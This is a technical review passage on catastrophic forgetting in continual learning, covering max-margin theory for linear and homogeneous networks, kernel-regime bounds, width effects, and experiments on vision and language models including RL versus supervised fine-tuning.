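The existing guarantees for a single pass through the tasks need other assumptions. Evron and colleagues require a random task order and a learner that solves each task completely. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* allows a fixed number of steps per task but requires the tasks to be perpendicular.

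Jung and colleagues also leave large step sizes to future work. The max-margin bias persists with such steps on a single dataset, but with several tasks, a large step on one can push another's scores far below zero, and the next step on that other task can then do the same to the first. Their proof does not rule out these swings continuing, because it applies only when the weights move slightly during each cycle.

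## Forgetting in nonlinear networks and what can be proved

In linear classifiers, training with a vanishing penalty never moves the weights further from any joint solution, because each task's feasible set is convex. Networks lack this property, so a network trained repeatedly on two tasks can fail to learn both, even when it could easily fit them together. There are two main kinds of positive results for networks. The first uses the geometry of margins and requires training to start close to a joint solution. The second assumes that the weights barely move during training and does not use the max-margin bias.

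### Projection onto sets that are not convex

Schliserman and colleagues extend the projection theorem of Evron and colleagues to homogeneous networks. As before, the learner starts from zero and λ is the strength of the penalty. In a network of order r, multiplying the weights by L^(1/r) multiplies every score by L. Let L = ln(1/λ). As λ goes to zero, the weights after each task, divided by L^(1/r), approach a nearest point of that task's feasible set. The learner therefore follows Sequential Max-Margin again, but only if it finds the global minimum of the penalised loss on every task, which ordinary training may not do.

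The nearest point may also not be unique. One of their illustrations is a network of two ReLU neurons with the score

max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

If the only example is a positive one at x = 2, the weights are feasible when the positive ones among w₁ and w₂ add up to at least 0.5. The feasible points closest to (−1, −1) are (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5), both 1.5 away. A tiny change in the starting point determines which one is closer. (−0.99, −1) moves to (0.5, −1), while (−1, −0.99) moves to (−1, 0.5). The two starting points are 0.014 apart and the results are more than 2 apart, which could not happen if the feasible set were convex, because projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart.

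Adding a second task shows how the weights can fail to move steadily closer to a joint solution. Suppose the second task has only one example, a positive one at x = −2. The weights (0.5, −0.5) solve both tasks, with one neuron for each. But starting from zero, the smallest weight change that fits task 1 uses both neurons equally and moves the weights to (0.25, 0.25), which increases their distance from the nearest joint solution from 0.71 to 0.79. Training on task 2 then moves them to (−0.25, −0.25), training on task 1 moves them back, and the cycle never ends. After each stage, the score on the other task is zero, which gives a hinge loss of 1.

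Whether the learner escapes the cycle depends on where it starts. From (0.04, −0.04), it also cycles forever. From (0.05, −0.05), training on task 1 moves it to (0.30, 0.20), then task 2 to (0.30, −0.50), and task 1 again to (0.50, −0.50), which solves both tasks.

### Four parameters and two tasks

The counterexample that Schliserman and colleagues prove in full uses a model with four parameters and the score

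(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

The score is linear in the input, with weights u₁² − v₁² and u₂² − v₂². Each task has one positive example, at (1/9 + ε, 1 − ε) for task 1 and (1/9 − ε, −1 − ε) for task 2, where ε is between 0 and 0.01. The numbers below ignore ε.

The first feature is weak but helps with both tasks. The second is strong, but the tasks need it with opposite signs. Adding the two constraints cancels the second feature and leaves u₁² − v₁² ≥ 9, so every joint solution needs a u₁ of size at least 3. (The theorem uses the looser figure of 2.) But from zero, the learner can fit task 1 much more cheaply by setting u₂ to 1. Later projections also change only u₂ and v₂:

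| Task just learned | u₁ and v₁ | u₂ | v₂ | u₂² − v₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.30 | −1 |

After every stage, the label times the score is 1 on the latest task and about −1 on the other. The theorem guarantees a hinge loss of at least 1.5 on one of the tasks, however often they repeat. The actual loss is close to 2, so the classifier never gets both tasks right.

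Under Sequential Max-Margin, an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same data gets both tasks right from the fifteenth cycle onward. Each projection adds a multiple of the current example to its weights, and both examples have a positive first feature, so the weight on that feature accumulates. In the four-parameter model, the score depends on the square of u₁, so a small change to u₁ from zero has almost no effect on the score.

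Schliserman and colleagues point out that the failure occurs on a set of datasets with positive measure, under any task order. It also occurs in regression, where the weights follow the same path and the squared error on one task stays at or above 3.

They add, without a detailed proof, that similar failures can arise from any start within a bounded region, including a random one, if the first feature is weak enough. This claim holds for any fixed number of stages but appears to be wrong for unlimited repetition. If u₁ is not exactly zero, every projection, on either task, multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1. These factors approach 1 slowly enough that u₁ keeps growing until both tasks fit. Starting from u₁ = 0.01, with the other parameters at zero, this takes more than a thousand stages. The two-neuron ReLU network is a more robust counterexample because it cycles forever from a whole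 region of starts around zero.

### Convergence from a nearby start

For smooth networks, repetition does work if training starts close enough to a joint solution. Let Θ\* be such a solution. Suppose that moving the weights by one unit changes any example's score by at most G, and changes the gradient of the score by at most β. Networks with squared ReLU can satisfy these conditions, at least in a bounded region, but ordinary ReLU networks cannot satisfy the second one everywhere. Schliserman and colleagues prove that if the start is within a radius δ of a suitable Θ\*, then after k stages with M tasks in random order, the expected distance to the joint feasible set is at most its starting value times

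exp(−k r² / (4M G²‖Θ\*‖²)).

In cyclic order, M² replaces M. The largest shortfall on any task is at most G times the distance, so forgetting vanishes exponentially too.

The order r appears because increasing all the weights by 1% raises every score by about r%. So if the largest shortfall near Θ\* is a small number h, moving outwards by about h‖Θ\*‖/r removes it. As in the linear case, the joint feasible set is therefore at most about G‖Θ\*‖/r times as far away as the furthest single task's set. In a linear classifier, r is 1 and G is the length of the longest input, so the square of this factor is the D of Evron and colleagues, and the theorem recovers their rates.

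The radius is

δ = c r / (β‖Θ\*‖), where (1 − c)^(−(M−1)) = 1 + r² / (2(M−1)G²‖Θ\*‖²).

A linear score has β = 0, so the starting weights can be anywhere. In the four-parameter model, the radius around the joint solution with u₁ = 3 is about 0.1. A network of order r ≥ 2 has a β of at least r(r − 1)/‖Θ\*‖², which limits δ to c‖Θ\*‖/(r − 1). With ten tasks and G‖Θ\*‖/r = 10, c is about 0.00006. The theorem then requires the starting weights to be no farther from Θ\* than 0.006% of its length.

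This matters for fine-tuning large pretrained models on one task after another, the application Schliserman and colleagues have in mind. They argue that such models often have a low loss on a new task before training on it, which suggests that the models start near a joint solution. But a low loss does not show that the weights are as close to that solution as the theorem requires, and the paper does not measure this distance in any real model. The step from training to projection also assumes that the weights start at zero. The paper suggests extending this step to models pretrained with a weight penalty of similar strength.

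The same constants may explain why deeper networks forget more. Each additional layer raises r by 1, whereas G typically grows exponentially with depth. If every layer can double the length of its input, going from two layers to eight multiplies r by 4 and G by about 64. The guaranteed rate depends on r²/G², so it falls by a factor of about 256 if ‖Θ\*‖ stays the same. The direction agrees with *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022), which reports more forgetting in fully connected networks with eight layers than with two. But a weaker guarantee does not prove that training is slower, because the rate gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance.

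### When the gradients stay fixed

An older line of theory avoids nonconvex sets by studying the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, in which the weights hardly change. In a very wide network with the usual scaling, small changes to many weights are enough to fit the data. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights then stays close to its initial value, so the network behaves like a linear model whose input features are those gradients.

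In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for forgetting in this regime. They used the squared loss and measured forgetting as the squared change in the old task's predictions. Suppose each task has one example, the two gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is a. If the network's prediction on the new example is off by e, correcting it changes the old prediction by ae, so forgetting is a²e². With a = 0.5 and e = 1, forgetting is 0.25.

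With more examples, the gradients of each task span a subspace, and a matrix of overlaps replaces *a*. Its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Forgetting also depends on the errors that remain on the new task and on how strongly the old predictions vary along the shared directions. The network therefore avoids forgetting if the two tasks' gradients are perpendicular, or if it already makes no errors on the new task, as when the two tasks are identical. A later task can also cancel the change that an earlier one caused.

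Doan and colleagues used the formula to analyse methods that remove the part of each update lying along stored gradients from old tasks. For plain training, the formula expresses forgetting in terms of the overlap between tasks, but predicting the size of that overlap requires a model of the data.

### Quadratic networks on clustered tasks

*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* provides one. In each of its tasks, the positive examples form clusters around μ and −μ, and the negative examples form clusters around ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular. This is a version of the XOR problem, and no linear classifier can separate the classes because opposite clusters have the same label. The cluster means of different tasks are also perpendicular to one another.

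The network has m hidden neurons with the activation t²/2 and fixed output weights of +1 or −1. It trains on each task in turn for T steps of plain gradient descent on the hinge loss, with step size η and n examples per task. Training uses no penalty or stored data and never returns to an earlier task.

In the kernel regime, training on a new task changes the score of an old example x by about

ηT × the average of y′(x·x′)²

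over the new task's examples x′ and their labels y′. New positive examples raise the old score, and new negative examples lower it. If the cluster means have length 1/√d in d dimensions, the same formula gives examples of the current task a label times score of about ηT/(2d²), so ηT must be of order d² for the network to learn anything. On an old task with perpendicular means, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. What remains is mostly sampling noise, which shrinks as the new task's dataset grows. Collecting more data for later tasks can therefore protect an earlier one.

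For a task followed by q others, out of K tasks in total, the paper proves that the change in training loss is at most of order

ηT√q/(d√n) + ηT√q/(d² × a power of log d) + η²T²K²/√m,

ignoring further logarithmic factors. The first term is the sampling noise. The second allows for noise in the old examples, which overlaps slightly with the new cluster means. The third is the error from treating the gradients as fixed, which only a wider network can reduce. Neither more data nor more width is enough alone.

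The paper shows that forgetting tends to zero as d grows if, up to logarithmic factors,

n = d²K, ηT = d² and m = d⁸K⁴.

All K tasks then also have a small training loss. For three tasks in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires 30,000 examples per task, 10,000 steps of size 1 and about 8 × 10^17 hidden neurons. Even then, the bound on forgetting shrinks only as the inverse of a power of log d, and the number of tasks can grow no faster than a power of log d.

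For the loss on new examples of an old task, the paper adds a bound on the gap between training and test loss. With q later tasks, this gap is at most of order

ηT e^(ηT(q+1)/√m)/n.

The proof compares two training runs that differ in one example of the old task and tracks how far their weights separate during later tasks. In a wide enough network the weights hardly separate, so the same choice of n, T and m also makes forgetting on new examples vanish.

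This guarantee holds for a single pass, as claim (c) requires, and relies on part of the starting point surviving, as in claim (a), but it does not depend on margin maximisation. Throughout training, label times score stays below 1, where the hinge loss is linear, so all examples have equal weight in the gradient and the support vectors never dominate. The guarantee also requires that the tasks not interfere systematically. If a new negative cluster lies at 45 degrees to an old positive one, equal training on the new task removes about half of the old score, and extra data does not help.

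Adding a penalty on moving away from the previous weights changes little in this regime. With a penalty of strength λ, training for T steps has the same effect as training without a penalty for

(1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/(ηλ)

steps. If η and λ are both 0.1, for example, 1,000 penalised steps are equivalent to about 100 ordinary ones. The penalty therefore works like early stopping, whereas the theorem of Schliserman and colleagues takes λ to zero and solves each penalised problem completely.

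The experiments support the predicted trends at far smaller widths. With three XOR tasks, larger datasets for the second and third tasks reduced forgetting of the first, whose dataset stayed the same size. This held for the quadratic network and for a network with a smoother activation and the logistic loss. Raising the width from 100 to 1,000 neurons helped, but raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. With six tasks, training for 4,000 steps per task instead of 2,000 lowered the loss on task 1 at first but raised it after the later tasks.

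On MNIST, the network learned to distinguish 0 from 1 using 50 images, then 2 from 3 using between 5 and 500 images. Averaged over 15 runs, the first task's loss generally rose less when the second task had more images. The same pattern appeared with the digits 4 to 7 and with four tasks made from photographs of clothing. These tasks are not perpendicular, so more data helped even outside the theorem's assumptions, though only on simple two-class problems.

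### What width can guarantee

In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, Guha and Lakshman (2024) study networks of any depth without modelling the data. They assume that training on a new task changes each layer, relative to its size, by at most a constant times W^(−p), where W is the width. From this they bound how far the outputs on old inputs can move. The bound shrinks like W^(−p) and grows in proportion to the number of later tasks. It also grows exponentially with depth, because each layer can amplify the changes made in earlier ones.

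Fitting the assumption to trained networks gave p = 0.311 on rotated MNIST digits and 0.12 on rotated images of clothing. If everything else in the bound stays the same, halving the bound takes a network about 9 times as wide for the digits and over 300 times as wide for the clothing. The theorem shows how small movement limits forgetting, but it assumes that wide networks move less and does not explain why. It also gives each task its own input and output layers, so using the model requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

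A wider network does not necessarily change less during training. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual scaling with one that keeps the features changing at the same rate at every width. It derives equations for an infinitely wide two-layer network that still learns features, so the overlap between two tasks' gradients changes during training. Solving these equations takes a lot of computation, and the simulations used only 30 MNIST images, but the results agreed with networks of finite width. Under the second scaling, forgetting does not disappear as the network widens. In this theory, width therefore reduces forgetting by making the features change less, not by adding parameters.

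Long training can remove that benefit even under the usual scaling. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that greater width does not reduce forgetting in fully trained networks, and Graldi and colleagues attribute this to features changing more during longer training. Max-margin theory gives another reason to expect this result, because the logistic loss keeps the weights growing on separable data, so a network of fixed width must eventually leave the kernel regime. Small weight movement therefore protects old tasks only if training stops early, whereas the max-margin bias determines the direction of the weights only after very long training.

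### Bounds without a model of the network

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, assume neither a kernel regime nor a particular architecture. They require only that the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate as the weights move. A step of size η on a new task then changes an old task's training loss by at most

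−η × (the inner product of the two tasks' gradients) + a constant × η².

Summing this over all later steps bounds the total rise in the old task's loss. The first part is the interaction behind Jung and colleagues' forgetting bound, and the theory does not predict its sign. Calculating the inner products requires the old data, so the bound can explain forgetting after the fact but cannot rule it out in advance.

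The second part depends on the learning-rate schedule. With N steps per task and a constant step size, each later task adds an amount proportional to N. If the step size shrinks like 1/t and resets at the start of each task, the amount each later task adds stays bounded as N grows. If the step size keeps shrinking across tasks instead of resetting, the total added by all later tasks falls like 1/N.

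That last schedule protects old tasks largely by training less on new ones. If each task has 1,000 steps and the step size is b/t, where t counts all steps so far, the step sizes add up to about 7.5b over the first task, 0.69b over the second and 0.11b over the tenth. Lengthening all the tasks equally does not help, because the total for the tenth task stays at about 0.11b.

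## Experiments on trained networks and language models

A direct test of the max-margin explanation would involve training a network on a new task, recording the margins of the old examples throughout, and checking whether the weights approach a joint max-margin solution. No published experiment appears to do this for a large network under ordinary training, although Jung and colleagues compared decision boundaries in a small one. Most studies record accuracy or loss, which measure how much a network forgets but not whether margin maximisation affected the forgetting.

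### Old-task margins when the weights may not move far

The closest experiment is in *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), which defines an example's margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, without dividing by the norm of the weights. If moving the weights by one unit changes any score by at most C, then moving them by a distance r lowers the correct score by at most Cr and raises any competing score by at most Cr, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Cr.

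The optimiser STABLE is Adam with a penalty on the distance from the previous task's weights. The penalty strengthens when that distance exceeds a fixed budget and weakens when it falls below it. In the experiments, the loss of margin and forgetting had a rank correlation between 0.94 and 0.97.

A high correlation is unsurprising, because a classifier forgets an example exactly when its margin falls below zero. The max-margin theorems rely on the weights growing without limit, which the budget prevents. The classifier also scores an image by the cosine similarity between its features and each class's average features, so longer feature vectors don't raise the scores. The experiment therefore supports limiting how far the weights move, but it does not show that gradient descent alone protects old margins.

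The comparison runs with plain Adam provide more evidence about unprotected training. Li and colleagues froze a pretrained vision transformer and trained only a small addition to it, either LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to some of the frozen weight matrices, or prompts, which are learned vectors that feed into each attention layer. Each task introduced two new classes and appeared only once. The table gives the final accuracy over all classes.

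| Addition | Training | ImageNet-R, 100 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | All classes together, Adam | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| LoRA | In sequence, Adam | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| LoRA | In sequence, STABLE | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Prompts | In sequence, Adam | 68.0% | 83.9% |
| Prompts | In sequence, STABLE | 73.0% | 87.9% |

With LoRA and plain Adam, accuracy fell almost to chance, which is 0.5% for the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Prompts trained with the same optimiser and learning rate kept most of what they had learned. When Li and colleagues divided ImageNet-R into ten tasks and used a different pretrained model, LoRA with plain Adam still reached 64%. How much a single pass preserves therefore depends on which weights training can change and how often the task switches.

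STABLE responds to an earlier finding that accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply just after a switch to a new one. The score on task 1 drops similarly in the earlier calculation with one example per task. At s = 0.6, it falls from 6.9 to 4.4 in the first unit of time on task 2, then takes about 1,600 units to reach zero. Misclassified new examples produce the largest gradients, so the first steps cause much of the drop.

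### What survives until a task returns

A network may relearn an old task quickly even after its accuracy on that task collapses. In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network to tell apart five classes of CIFAR-100, then trained it to convergence on a series of distractor tasks, each with five other classes and scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the first task collapsed between visits, even when it was trained on again every five tasks.

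They also measured accuracy after retraining on the first task for a single pass through its data. This accuracy declined only slowly over the distractor tasks. When the first task returned regularly, the accuracy rose over time, and it rose faster when the task returned more often. Some effect of the first task therefore survived, as in claim (a), but not enough to keep the predictions correct.

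In longer experiments, each task contained a random subset of the classes. With two of MNIST's ten digits per task, each digit appeared once every five tasks on average. During the first few tasks, the network seemed to learn only the current digits. Over hundreds of tasks, accuracy on all ten digits rose until, for most training methods, it matched that of ordinary training on shuffled data.

Claim (b) predicts this outcome, which resembles the convergence that Jung and colleagues prove for linear classifiers. But Lesort and colleagues did not measure margins or compare the weights with a joint solution, and features that remain useful across tasks could produce the same rise in accuracy.

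The most reliable method changed plain training slightly. It removed momentum, which carries gradients from the previous task into the next one, and masked the outputs of absent classes. Without masking, training on the digits 3 and 7 lowers the scores of the other eight digits on every image, because the cross-entropy loss falls whenever a competing score falls. This interference does not arise in the two-label theory, where all tasks share the same two labels. Adam and momentum also worked without masking, but they were more sensitive to their settings.

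Language models can recover from forgetting even before they see the old data again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order. The model took ten gradient steps on each article and went through the sequence five times. In the second pass, its loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article, then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

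When Yang and colleagues shuffled the other articles on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article came up again. From the second pass onward, the average loss on the article the model was about to train on was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. Models with 410 million parameters or more showed a much stronger effect than one with 160 million. Randomly initialised models showed it too, though more weakly, and so did some image classifiers.

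Margin maximisation is unlikely to explain the recovery, which depends on the fixed order, because in the linear theory cyclic and random orders lead to the same solution. Yang and colleagues found early evidence that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly, so training on one also helps with the next. Training on an article helped nearly as much with the one before it, so the model was not simply learning to predict what came next.

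Newer language models still forget a lot in a single pass through a series of tasks. *LiT* (2026) reports sequential LoRA training of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models on eight language tasks. Scores on earlier tasks sometimes dropped sharply and then partly recovered, even though no task was repeated. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the score on the MeetingBank task fell to 16.3 after all eight tasks. With the paper's own method, the score on that task started lower but ended at 57.9. Again, these scores do not measure margins.

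### Wider networks, mostly after short training

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) made the best-known measurements of how network width affects forgetting, in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST digits at five successive rotations, from 0 to 90 degrees, with five passes through the data per task. They measured forgetting as a task's best accuracy minus its final accuracy. Widening the layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. In a convolutional network trained on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, making the layers eight times as wide reduced average forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points.

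The wider networks forgot less, and they also learned new tasks better. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on each task just after training rose from 81.1% to 87.5% as width increased. Adding depth did not help and sometimes increased forgetting.

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the benefit to gradients that are closer to perpendicular between tasks and to smaller relative changes in the weights. They also argue that capacity alone cannot explain forgetting, because a linear model and a two-layer network without ReLU can represent the same functions and yet forget different amounts. Suppose task 1 has the input (1, 0), task 2 has the input (0, 1), and both have a target of 1. A linear regression model learns task 2 without changing its prediction on task 1. Suppose instead that a network with one hidden unit and the output v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) starts task 2 with v = w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Gradient flow on task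 2 raises v to about 1.27, and because both tasks use v, the prediction on task 1 also rises from 1 to about 1.27.

Longer training weakens the evidence that wider networks forget less. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports tests of three kinds of convolutional network, trained long enough to fit every example, on two tasks made from CIFAR-10. The wider networks learned each task better, but the drop in accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, training to high accuracy increased average forgetting, partly because the networks had more accuracy to lose. The weights moved a lot even in networks wider than those in common use.

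Width therefore seems to help most before a network has fitted all its training data. Lyu and Li's guarantee that the margin rises applies only after that point, so the benefit of width probably comes from limited weight movement, as in the kernel regime.

### New updates that harm old tasks

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that updates for a new task fall disproportionately along the directions in weight space where the old task's loss rises most steeply. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the new task's update lay along the steepest 0.06% of the old task's directions. A random update would mostly miss the steep directions and do little damage to the old task, because a trained network has only a few of them.

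To measure the effect, they approximate the rise in the old task's loss as

½ × alignment × (squared length of the update) × (average curvature of the old loss).

Alignment equals 1 for random updates, but in the experiments it was on the order of a thousand. It stayed large even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data cannot fully explain the high alignment.

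Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the low rank of trained weight matrices, which have a few large singular values and many small ones. The old task's steep directions and the new task's gradients both depend on these matrices, which confine them to the same small set of directions. For deep linear networks at the first step of the new task, they derive a lower bound on the alignment of roughly

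(number of weights) / (2 × input dimension × effective rank).

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that dominate the relation between the old inputs and targets. In a three-layer network with 100 units per layer and an effective rank of 5, the bound is 30,000/(2 × 100 × 5) = 30. With a single layer, the effective rank in the formula equals the input dimension, and the bound is only 1/2. The mechanism is therefore absent from linear models, and the strongest results on sequential training are for linear models.

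The derivation uses the squared loss and a penalty on the norm of the weights, so it does not test margin maximisation. But a preference for large margins could help create the low rank that makes old tasks vulnerable to forgetting. In a deep linear network with a single output, the weights with the largest normalised margin have rank 1 in every layer, because any further direction would add to the norm without raising the scores.

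Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining made some language models perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. The calculation with one example per task suggested instead that longer training on the first task might protect it, since a higher old score delayed forgetting.

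These checkpoints came from one pretraining run, so they also differed in their final learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each and lowered the learning rate to zero every time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened these predictions more after longer pretraining. At high enough learning rates, the extra damage eventually outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

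A linear classifier on separable data should become less sensitive to noise in its weights as it trains longer, because the weight vector grows and noise of a fixed size turns it by a smaller angle. Language pretraining differs because the same text can continue in several ways, so no model can predict every next token with certainty, and the loss cannot fall to zero as the weights grow. The results are therefore consistent with the max-margin theorem, but they show that what it implies about longer early training does not hold for language models in general.

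The effect may depend on the amount of data per parameter. Springer and colleagues found it in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter, but not in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

### Which examples a network remembers

Margins might also explain why a network forgets some examples and keeps others. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained networks on a single dataset and counted how often each example went from correctly to incorrectly classified between one presentation and the next. In five runs, networks never forgot 91.7% of the MNIST training examples after first learning them, compared with 31.3% for CIFAR-10. Removing the 30% of CIFAR-10 images that networks forgot least barely affected accuracy on new images.

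"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" compares forgettable examples to support vectors, and one of its experiments fits the comparison well. The experiment alternated training between 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had. Training on the forgettable images hardly reduced accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable images caused severe forgetting of the forgettable ones. A max-margin classifier would behave this way, because its support vectors determine the boundary for all the other examples. However, unforgettable images are also typical of their classes, so almost any good classifier would get them right, whether or not it maximized the margin.

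Toneva and colleagues measured margins only at the moments when the network had just forgotten an example. Examples that the network forgot more often had more negative margins at those moments, with a rank correlation of −0.74. This correlation concerns how badly the network misclassifies an example after forgetting it, so it does not show whether a large margin beforehand would have protected the example.

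Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other half, with separate outputs for the two tasks. For each image in the first task's test set, they recorded the share of training passes after which the network classified it correctly, but they did not report margins. The earlier the networks learned an image, the better they remembered it after the second task, with a correlation of 0.995. That figure appears to describe averages over groups of images, so it overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a network will remember any one image. The networks forgot images in the same order when they replayed some stored examples.

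The network has had more time to raise the scores of examples it learned early, so this pattern could be explained by margins, but also by simple features that the second task preserves. Recording each image's margin when training switches to the second task would help separate these explanations.

The pattern changes when the second dataset comes from the same source as the first. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit one half of a dataset perfectly, then continued training them on the other half. They had mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 images in each half. The networks quickly forgot the wrong labels from the first half but kept most of the correct ones. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image chosen at random, the network forgot the mislabelled one first about 94% of the time.

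In a mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks learned the CIFAR-10 images more slowly than the MNIST images but did not forget them faster. This differs from the result of Hacohen and Tuytelaars, probably because the second half contained the same classes, so training on it still reinforced the correct labels of the difficult examples, though not arbitrary wrong labels.

Maini and colleagues relate their results to an overparameterised linear model, whose weights eventually approach the minimum-norm solution for the second half alone. With this solution, the model classifies difficult but common examples correctly and forgets examples from very rare groups. The max-margin theorem leads to a similar conclusion about the limit of training on a second task.

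Maini and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes. The first images it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. The network had apparently used the background as a shortcut and memorised the exceptions, as the max-margin classifier did in the earlier shortcut example. These experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because they recorded when predictions changed and did not measure margins.

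### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser

There is clearer experimental evidence that other biases of training algorithms protect against forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 models with either Muon or AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. They then fine-tuned each model on mathematics, instructions or code. Because a lower learning rate usually reduces both learning and forgetting, they tried many learning rates and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Models always forgot least when fine-tuned with the same optimiser used in pretraining.

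The result also held for Llama-2-7B, a model pretrained with AdamW. Fine-tuning all its weights on mathematics with AdamW gave a better tradeoff than using Muon or LoRA. Liu and colleagues had no Muon-pretrained model of that size, so they could not test the reverse case.

Liu and colleagues base their explanation on activations, the numbers that pass between layers. AdamW produces sparser activations than Muon, which changes how steeply the pretraining loss rises in different directions. An update from the optimiser used in pretraining is better matched to these differences in steepness, so it raises the pretraining loss less. Adam and Muon also tend to maximise margins in different norms, but Liu and colleagues did not measure margins. Their analysis assumes that pretraining ends near a minimum of the loss, whereas the max-margin theorems describe weights that grow without limit.

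Of the optimisers tested in the GPT-2 experiments, plain stochastic gradient descent is the closest to the method that Jung and colleagues analyse. It learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more than the other optimisers at the same level of learning. Its Euclidean bias therefore gave no visible advantage in a single round of fine-tuning, where the old data did not return.

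### Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate given answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and tool use with Qwen 2.5 3B, and on a simulated robot task with a 7-billion-parameter model. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved older abilities much better, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

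Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting across both methods was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and clothing, and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, the total absolute change in the weights explained only 34%, and two other measures of weight change explained 58%.

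This is consistent with the bounds that limit forgetting by limiting weight movement, because a small enough movement still guarantees little forgetting. But it suggests that when the weights move further, the distance they move predicts forgetting poorly. One reason, based on the result of Peng and colleagues, is that two updates of the same length can cause very different amounts of forgetting.

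Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful model with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.6. The closest distribution with only correct answers keeps their ratio and assigns them 0.25 and 0.75. Its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Supervised training that always demonstrates the first answer moves the probabilities to 1 and 0, a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30.

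Like Sequential Max-Margin, this selects the nearest solution of the new task, but the distance is between distributions of answers instead of between weights. The theorem also requires convexity, here of the set of possible models, a condition that neural networks generally do not satisfy. It measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the best predictor, though the theorem's version still explained 93% of the variation in the small experiment.

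Two further tests suggest that the protection comes from the answers used for training, not the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's tradeoff. In the small experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Neither result depends on a preference for large margins.

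The old margin does play a role in a linear analysis of the same contrast. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses among several phrasings of two possible answers, such as yes and no. Both tasks have the same rule for the correct answer, and the teacher always answers correctly but prefers some phrasings. Under supervised training, the model also learns this preference, which can change its answer to an old question.

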